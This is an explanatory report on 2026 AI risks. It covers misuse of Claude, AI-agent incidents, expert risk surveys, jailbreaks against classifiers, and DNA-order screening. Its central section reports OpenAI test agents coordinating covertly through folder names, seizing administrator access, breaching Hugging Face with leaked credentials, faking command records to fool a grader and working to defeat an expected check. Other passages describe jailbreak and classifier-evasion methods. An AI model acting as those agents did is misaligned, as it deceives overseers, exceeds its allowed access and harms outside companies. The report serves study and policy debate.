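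Anthropic treats the scientists' disguised access as a warning sign, but anyone in a country without official access has to hide their location to use Claude, even for cancer research. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports, which is harder to explain innocently but could still reflect ordinary scientific or government secrecy.

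The five cases are good evidence that capable scientists want these models for sensitive work and can get access to them, but weak evidence that anyone is building a weapon with AI.

### Unseen cases and future rates

Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not how they use other companies' models or run open-weight models on their own computers. It chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. The company also has an interest in how people read these cases. They support its argument for tighter control over who can use powerful models, but they also embarrass it because Claude did much of the hacking. Security firms that investigate attacks are more independent of the AI companies, but they sell protection against such attacks.

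Counting the published cases would not show how common misuse is. Suppose a company finds 20 cases in a year. If it catches half of all misuse, there were 40 cases, but if it catches a tenth, there were 200. A company that doubles its detection rate will report twice as many cases even if misuse has not changed. Hackers who use stolen accounts make detection harder because their activity appears to come from the legitimate owner.

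The long history of attacks without AI does not give a reliable rate for the worst attacks. If a certain kind of disaster has not happened in 30 years, its true rate could still be as high as about 10% a year, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. This calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but more capable AI would change them.

We also can't estimate from the published 2026 cases how many people would attempt something worse with a stronger model and no safeguards, because most of those cases involve weaker models than the best available. Anthropic found that none of the misuse in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or misuse may have gone unnoticed.

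## Incidents in which AI agents acted without permission

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face while taking a test. Nobody had told them to attack it. Outsiders know more about this breach than about any other case of AI agents acting without permission on real systems, because two detailed reports on it appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report, and the other is an outside study. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

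### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact each other.

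The test includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. A task in that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unnamed OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

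### Warnings before the attack

The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a missing file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and left their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

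On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, replaced the server with a clean one and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the message board was.

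Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That conclusion is fair, because the company fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control but then restarted the same test with the same impossible tasks.

### How the agents coordinated

Within a day of the restart, agents were leaving messages on the new server by creating folders whose names were the messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

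The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. It later handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others.

The agents also invented rules as they worked. They set up mailboxes and ways to put shared work on hold or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none of them answered.

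Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would teach the others something. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI describes this as agents choosing to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. But many of these agents had little to lose, because the organisers looked for ones that had nearly used up their budgets. Another agent cancelled its experiment minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own score too high.

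### The attack on Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the formula that generates the flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They held back from submitting the flags because they had read a paper about the test and expected a second grader to check how they had obtained each one. They spent days trying to fool this grader. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

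The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' login credentials that had leaked onto the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data, which made a server reveal secrets. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in.

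By that afternoon the agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 data-processing servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents learned little that would have helped them fool the grader.

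About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. At least one agent called the plan malicious and did not take part.

### What drove the agents

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass, and OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. This explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to pass the test.

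At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts also showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their work, and about 7% succeeded in faking the record of a command or its result. The fakes that the investigators found were all small trials, and in every case they saw, the target was the automated grader, not people. That is only mildly reassuring, since a person who read the same record would be deceived too.

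The two reports seem to disagree about the extent of the tampering. OpenAI says it did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be true only if the monitors use logs other than those transcripts.

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to channels the agents improvised.

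### How the breach ended and came to light

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main organisers, shut down at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process was responsible. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data.

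On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity on its own research systems, where agents had taken control of a cluster of computers. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI made the connection nine days after secrets were first taken from a Hugging Face server, and only because agents had triggered an alert on OpenAI's own systems. It announced its role on 21 July.

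OpenAI's responders stopped the test, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and cut off outgoing connections. By 23 July they had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Shutting down the agents did not remove the keys and code they had left on the package server. On 19 July, agents running a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access. The new agents could therefore continue the intrusion even though no earlier agent had copied itself.

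### How much the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because it matches the result of a simple text search of the transcripts. The account of the agents' motives depends more on the model's summaries.

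OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour. METR wants independent investigations to cover both questions and, according to The Decoder, thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

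### A security failure or misaligned agents?

In its assessment of 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the breach met all three of its conditions for loss of control. The agents had a misaligned goal, which was to cheat. They had the capability to find flaws that nobody knew about, and their environment included a shared server and safeguards that failed. According to the panel's brief, as quoted by Common Dreams, network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once.

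A plainer reading, which the panel calls the default, is that OpenAI neglected basic security. Many jobs shared one password for the package server, the classifiers were off, and staff let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that its customers' agents run with, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own results, some of them preliminary, and it got them after it knew what to look for.

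A hundredfold reduction may also protect less against a group of agents than against a single agent. One agent found both the leaked credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others then used them. With the customer safeguards in place, far fewer agents would probably have joined in, but one agent's discovery could still have spread to all the others taking part.

Not every failure was basic, because the agents used flaws in the package server that its maker did not know about. The agents were looking for a way out because they were misaligned, and poor security let their cheating reach another company, Hugging Face. Better isolation would have kept them out, but they would still have tried to cheat. OpenAI has to fix both the misalignment and the security, and the security is easier to check.

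### How close was this to a loss of control?

OpenAI arguably lost control for several days in the panel's broad sense of the term, since it could not stop an attack it did not know about. The incident does not meet the stricter standard of Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control. Once it understood what was happening, it shut down nearly everything within days.

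The agents stored files and ran commands on other companies' computers, but this was not a lasting escape. They depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the organisers stopped when their runs ended. They collected passwords and administrator accounts, as an AI attempting a takeover might, but they did it to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That caution may have limited the damage.

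The agents were trying to fool a grader, not to build a better model, so the breach was not a case of self-improvement either. It is still relevant to automated AI research, because the agents were trying to falsify test results and broke into systems that OpenAI uses to train and test its models. If AI systems did more of the training and testing, a company could end up choosing its next model based on scores that its current models had faked.

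The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. That caution is justified, since the attack faded largely because of a mass shutdown that the investigators could not explain.

### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face breach was the largest of several incidents. All those in the table happened during research or testing, when developers often leave out the safeguards they use for customers.

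| When | Setting | What the agents did | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's cyber tests, set up incorrectly | Breached three outside organisations | 30 July |
| 26 May | A research run at OpenAI | Used leaked Hugging Face credentials to build a relay to the internet | August |
| 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI's cyber tests, before the restart | Took over the package server | August |
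| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI's cyber tests, after the restart | Breached Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| July | AISI's cyber tests | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | By late August |
| 20 September | A training run at OpenAI | Got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | By 25 September |

Only AISI's case has a published number of runs, so a rate can be calculated only for that case. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of the runs, but there were so few runs that the true rate could be from about 4% to 14%. This rate applies only to the models and tests in that case.

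The public often learned of the earlier incidents months after they happened. Late detection explains only some of that delay, because OpenAI staff had noticed the message board in May. The much shorter delay in September could mean that OpenAI had improved its monitoring or had become quicker to disclose incidents. Neither change would help with an incident that nobody detects. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and published what it knew before OpenAI had made the connection, but a smaller company might not have noticed them.

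## Expert surveys, forecasts and disagreements

None of the incidents of 2026 came close to killing a million people, so any estimate of the probability of such a disaster has to rely on judgement. Researchers have surveyed biologists, forecasters and AI specialists, and several prominent people have given their own estimates. The answers range from less than 1% to more than 99%, partly because people were answering different questions.

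### A survey of 24 risks

In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

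Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming nobody took new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming instead that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, the experts put both at 12% on average.

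Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported this as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". That overstates the result, because a large enough financial loss also counted. A cyberattack a little over ten times as costly as NotPetya could qualify without killing anyone.

The figures also can't be added together, because some risks fall into more than one category. An AI system that helps make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen.

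An average can also hide strong disagreement. If four experts say 4% and a fifth says 90%, the average is about 21%, though none of them gave a figure close to that. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts did disagree sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The researchers also acknowledge that worried people may have been more likely to take part, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

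### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

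The experts also considered a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate for that world was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept frontier models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA screened customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply to a world with equally capable open-weight models.

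Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that the risk is lower than 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was under way or awaiting its results. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was still 0.3%, although AI had already passed the virology test. The respondents were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's result. A high test score may also have seemed more dangerous as a distant prospect than it did once ordinary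 chatbots had achieved it.

The same respondents predicted what percentage of novices with AI would complete the trial's three core tasks. The median prediction was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters, and the actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, so the gap between virologists and superforecasters is uncertain, but all of them expected AI to help more than it did. Specialists had underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

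When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model that combines historical cases and expert estimates. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or technology to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, although most years would have no such epidemic. These figures imply that an average epidemic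 of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people.

### What AI researchers think about automated research

The surveys of disasters contain little about self-improvement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Of the 25, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would amplify every other danger, and 17 feared that people would adapt too slowly.

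Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical about explosive growth. The company researchers have seen more evidence, and one said that earlier objections had repeatedly turned out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics have a bias too, since some said that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation or funding.

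Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but in 16 of the interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, mainly about computing power and sometimes about data. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. A model trained on typical examples may be especially bad at recognising the exceptions.

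These doubts deserve more weight than the count of 20 out of 25. The sample was too small and not random, so we can't use it to estimate what share of AI researchers is worried, but the strength of an argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on how many people make it. The interviews also took place before Anthropic and OpenAI published their automation figures in 2026, though judging by Naam's critique of OpenAI's data, those figures probably would not have resolved the disagreement.

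### Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates

At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the research on making AI pursue the aims people intend. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the race to build superintelligence, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). This is his personal estimate, not Anthropic's. According to MyJoyOnline, he called the risk from existing models low but said he was worried about AI that might soon be able to improve itself.

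Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people suspected a marketing ploy because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But a marketing ploy would be unlikely to include Hubinger's other statement, that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

In his November lectures, Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, but he did not give a probability for that period. He separately estimates a roughly 50% chance of a takeover if AI is built as fast and as easily as possible. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He also says there is no comparable set of past events from which to calculate a probability. He thinks a takeover could kill many people, but would not necessarily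 kill everyone.

According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and people would make it safe. So his greater alarm is more informative than the same view from someone who always expected disaster, though it is still one person's judgement.

Other individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean only extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton says anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

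### The sceptics' reasons

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the security company SentinelOne and advises OpenAI, calls the doomsday arguments science fiction that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking". Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, says that the warnings are usually vague hypotheticals. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), he says that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood warrants.

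The warnings are vague, and Coxon himself wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", the Los Angeles Times reports. This makes the warnings hard to test, so people who ask governments to act on them should say which steps they expect to lead to harm and what evidence would count against their view. The vagueness doesn't make the danger less likely, since any detailed scenario is less probable than the general outcome it illustrates.

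Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the Delphi study, told ABC News that he gives credence to the idea of AI escaping control, but that "there's a lot of uncertainty about how feasible the recursive feedback loop is". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

In biosecurity, sceptics point to practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and learning laboratory skills. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that media reports featuring industry and think-tank chief executives helped shape the public debate. The Hong trial supports the sceptics' case for novices using mid-2025 models, but provides much less evidence about trained biologists.

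Specialists in industrial systems, such as Kaspersky's researchers, similarly say that an attacker has to understand a plant well. That is a good reason to doubt that a long blackout is easy to cause today, but it is less reassuring about future models, which might supply some of that understanding.

### Why the numbers can't be combined

| Estimate from | Event | Period | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
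| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | Five years, to 2030 | No new measures | 21.0% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | None | 0.3% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | One year | AI greatly increases the number of capable people | 1.0% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
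| Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | AI built as fast and as easily as possible | About 50% |

The average of the last two rows, about 30%, isn't the probability of any single outcome, because one number is for extinction and the other is for a takeover that some people might survive. Also, only one of the numbers depends on how companies behave.

Converting the estimates to the same period does little to reconcile them. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times the epidemic estimate. Both could still be right, because only one of the surveys counts a financial disaster. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, but one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

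Surveys also differ in who responds. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, and therefore to appear in a survey of AI risk experts. Surveying more people from the same field would make the average more precise but would not remove that bias.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting these events. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain, but there will be no series of human extinctions to check forecasts against. If people are still here in ten years, their survival will barely distinguish a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then from one who gave 0.1%, since both thought survival was likely.

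### Disagreements that could be tested

Another trial could largely answer the question of how much current models help novices in a laboratory. Most respondents in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected little change. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI (about five in a group of 77) would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The respondents also agreed in advance on what a higher success rate would mean, which is rare in this debate. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded (about 19 of 77), compared with 5% of those without it, they would put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.7%.

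A test of research judgement could address the sceptics' main doubt about self-improvement. AI systems and human researchers could each propose experiments for the same computing budget, and judges could rate the results without knowing who had proposed each experiment. The test would need many proposals, because the best ideas are rare.

The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also named milestones that would change their minds, including AI that can do 40-hour tasks and AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Whether either has been reached can depend on how it is measured. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11 hours or 71 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating. Anthropic's staff have already reported a twelvefold gain in their productivity, while the company's pace of progress only about doubled. Unless sceptics and believers agree on the measurements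 beforehand, each side could claim the result proved it right.

Researchers can test whether an agent breaks rules in a simulation, but no safe experiment can show what a system would do if it really could overpower everyone. Researchers also can't measure how many people would start a pandemic if doing so became easy.

Some of the disagreement is about values. Two people could both put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year and still disagree about slowing AI down, because one cares more about the medicines that a delay would postpone.

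## Safeguards against pandemics and cyberattacks

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that, if AI let many amateurs make a virus, keeping models closed and well protected and screening DNA orders could together cut the risk of a human-caused epidemic by about two-thirds. Protected models make dangerous knowledge harder to get, and screening does the same for materials. Neither helps once a virus is spreading or a hacker is inside a power company's network, so those stages need other safeguards.

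### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal depends on the model recognising the danger. The GTG-1002 hackers got past Claude's training by posing as security testers. A prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse is called a jailbreak.

Companies therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read conversations and stop the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless by itself. The new classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

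Anthropic had people attack both versions in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate per query roughly halved, but with only two weaknesses found in the new system, luck could easily explain the difference. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions from the old system, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one did so on the new system, and it took 100 hours.

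The new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old system. The team reduced this by having a lightweight check read every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the lightweight check is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, and the system needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of the first new classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system. Most of these interruptions were presumably false alarms. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

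That is good evidence of protection against amateurs but weaker evidence of protection against a determined team, because experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. One method cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%, though the gap between them suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

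Classifiers can't detect a user's intentions, which is how a poxvirus grant application got past Anthropic's filter. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where defenders have to ask many of the same questions as attackers.

### Training data, access and theft

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for biology, using stand-ins for truly dangerous knowledge. It argues that methods applied after pre-training usually fail to remove the knowledge thoroughly, so someone who trains the model further may bring it back. Filtering the data from the start made the models more resistant to tampering, but the study leaves open how well this works for larger and more capable models. A model with web access could also look up what it never learned, and vaccine researchers may need some of the missing knowledge.

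Companies can also check who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI similarly planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This approach lets defenders do work that a classifier would block, but it depends on the identity check, which people can get around with stolen accounts or through an intermediary like the platform that the chikungunya researchers used.

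Refusal training, classifiers and identity checks offer little protection if somebody steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model elsewhere and retrain it. Companies can limit which staff and programs have access to the weights and how fast data can leave their computers. For example, copying two terabytes of weights over a connection limited to ten megabytes per second would take more than two days, which gives the company time to notice. The Hugging Face breach, in which agents took over servers inside OpenAI, showed that companies also have to protect their systems from their own agents. Outsiders can't easily judge how well a company protects its weights, since a careful thief might leave no trace.

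### Why most of this fails for open-weight models

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. Users can then train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it without classifiers or identity checks. The developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers a danger. Filtering dangerous texts out of the training data still offers some protection, but someone with those texts and enough computing power can try to restore the knowledge by training the model on them.

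If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, restrictions on closed models give defenders only months of extra time. This is one reason biosecurity specialists put so much effort into controlling physical materials.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed AI model, an open one or a textbook.

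AI can weaken the first check by redesigning a protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything in the database. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team showed on computers that AI tools could redesign toxins to keep their structure, and perhaps their function, while evading the screening software. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* explains that the team then worked quietly with others to repair the software. The repair took ten months, according to AI Magazine's *How Microsoft Used AI to Uncover Flaws in Biosecurity Tech*. Afterwards the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The 3% it missed were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would work as toxins.

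*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four repaired programs on short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters). A third missed too many, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The test used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four programs had already caught at full length, so it does not measure how many redesigned proteins would escape detection altogether.

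The researchers, several of whom work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, acknowledge that existing software will be "rendered ineffective" if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Current design tools seem largely unable to do this. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of what it resembles, is not ready for use.

Suppliers' screening can fail even without AI. In a test described in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza genome to an invented organisation with no laboratory. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the industry's screening consortium. Better software would fix only part of this problem, because the suppliers also failed to establish who the customer was.

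### Which countries require screening

On 5 November 2026 the United States issued its first DNA screening policy to include independent checks and penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers and report flagged orders. The national standards agency, NIST, will test the screening software. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

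The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also does not cover benchtop machines already in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report.

Bills in Congress would extend the screening of DNA orders to everyone. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June calling for screening to be required by law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies would bear little of the cost, but some DNA suppliers want a law too. Gammack, who works at one such supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier may lose orders to competitors that skip screening.

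In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) found less binding arrangements elsewhere. Britain is considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

| Place | Rules on screening |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding for federally funded research, in stages until October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed law covering all suppliers; adoption expected in 2027 |
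| New Zealand | Proposed law, stalled by a dispute over genetic modification |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024 |
| China and India | No national policy, though some large Chinese suppliers say they screen |

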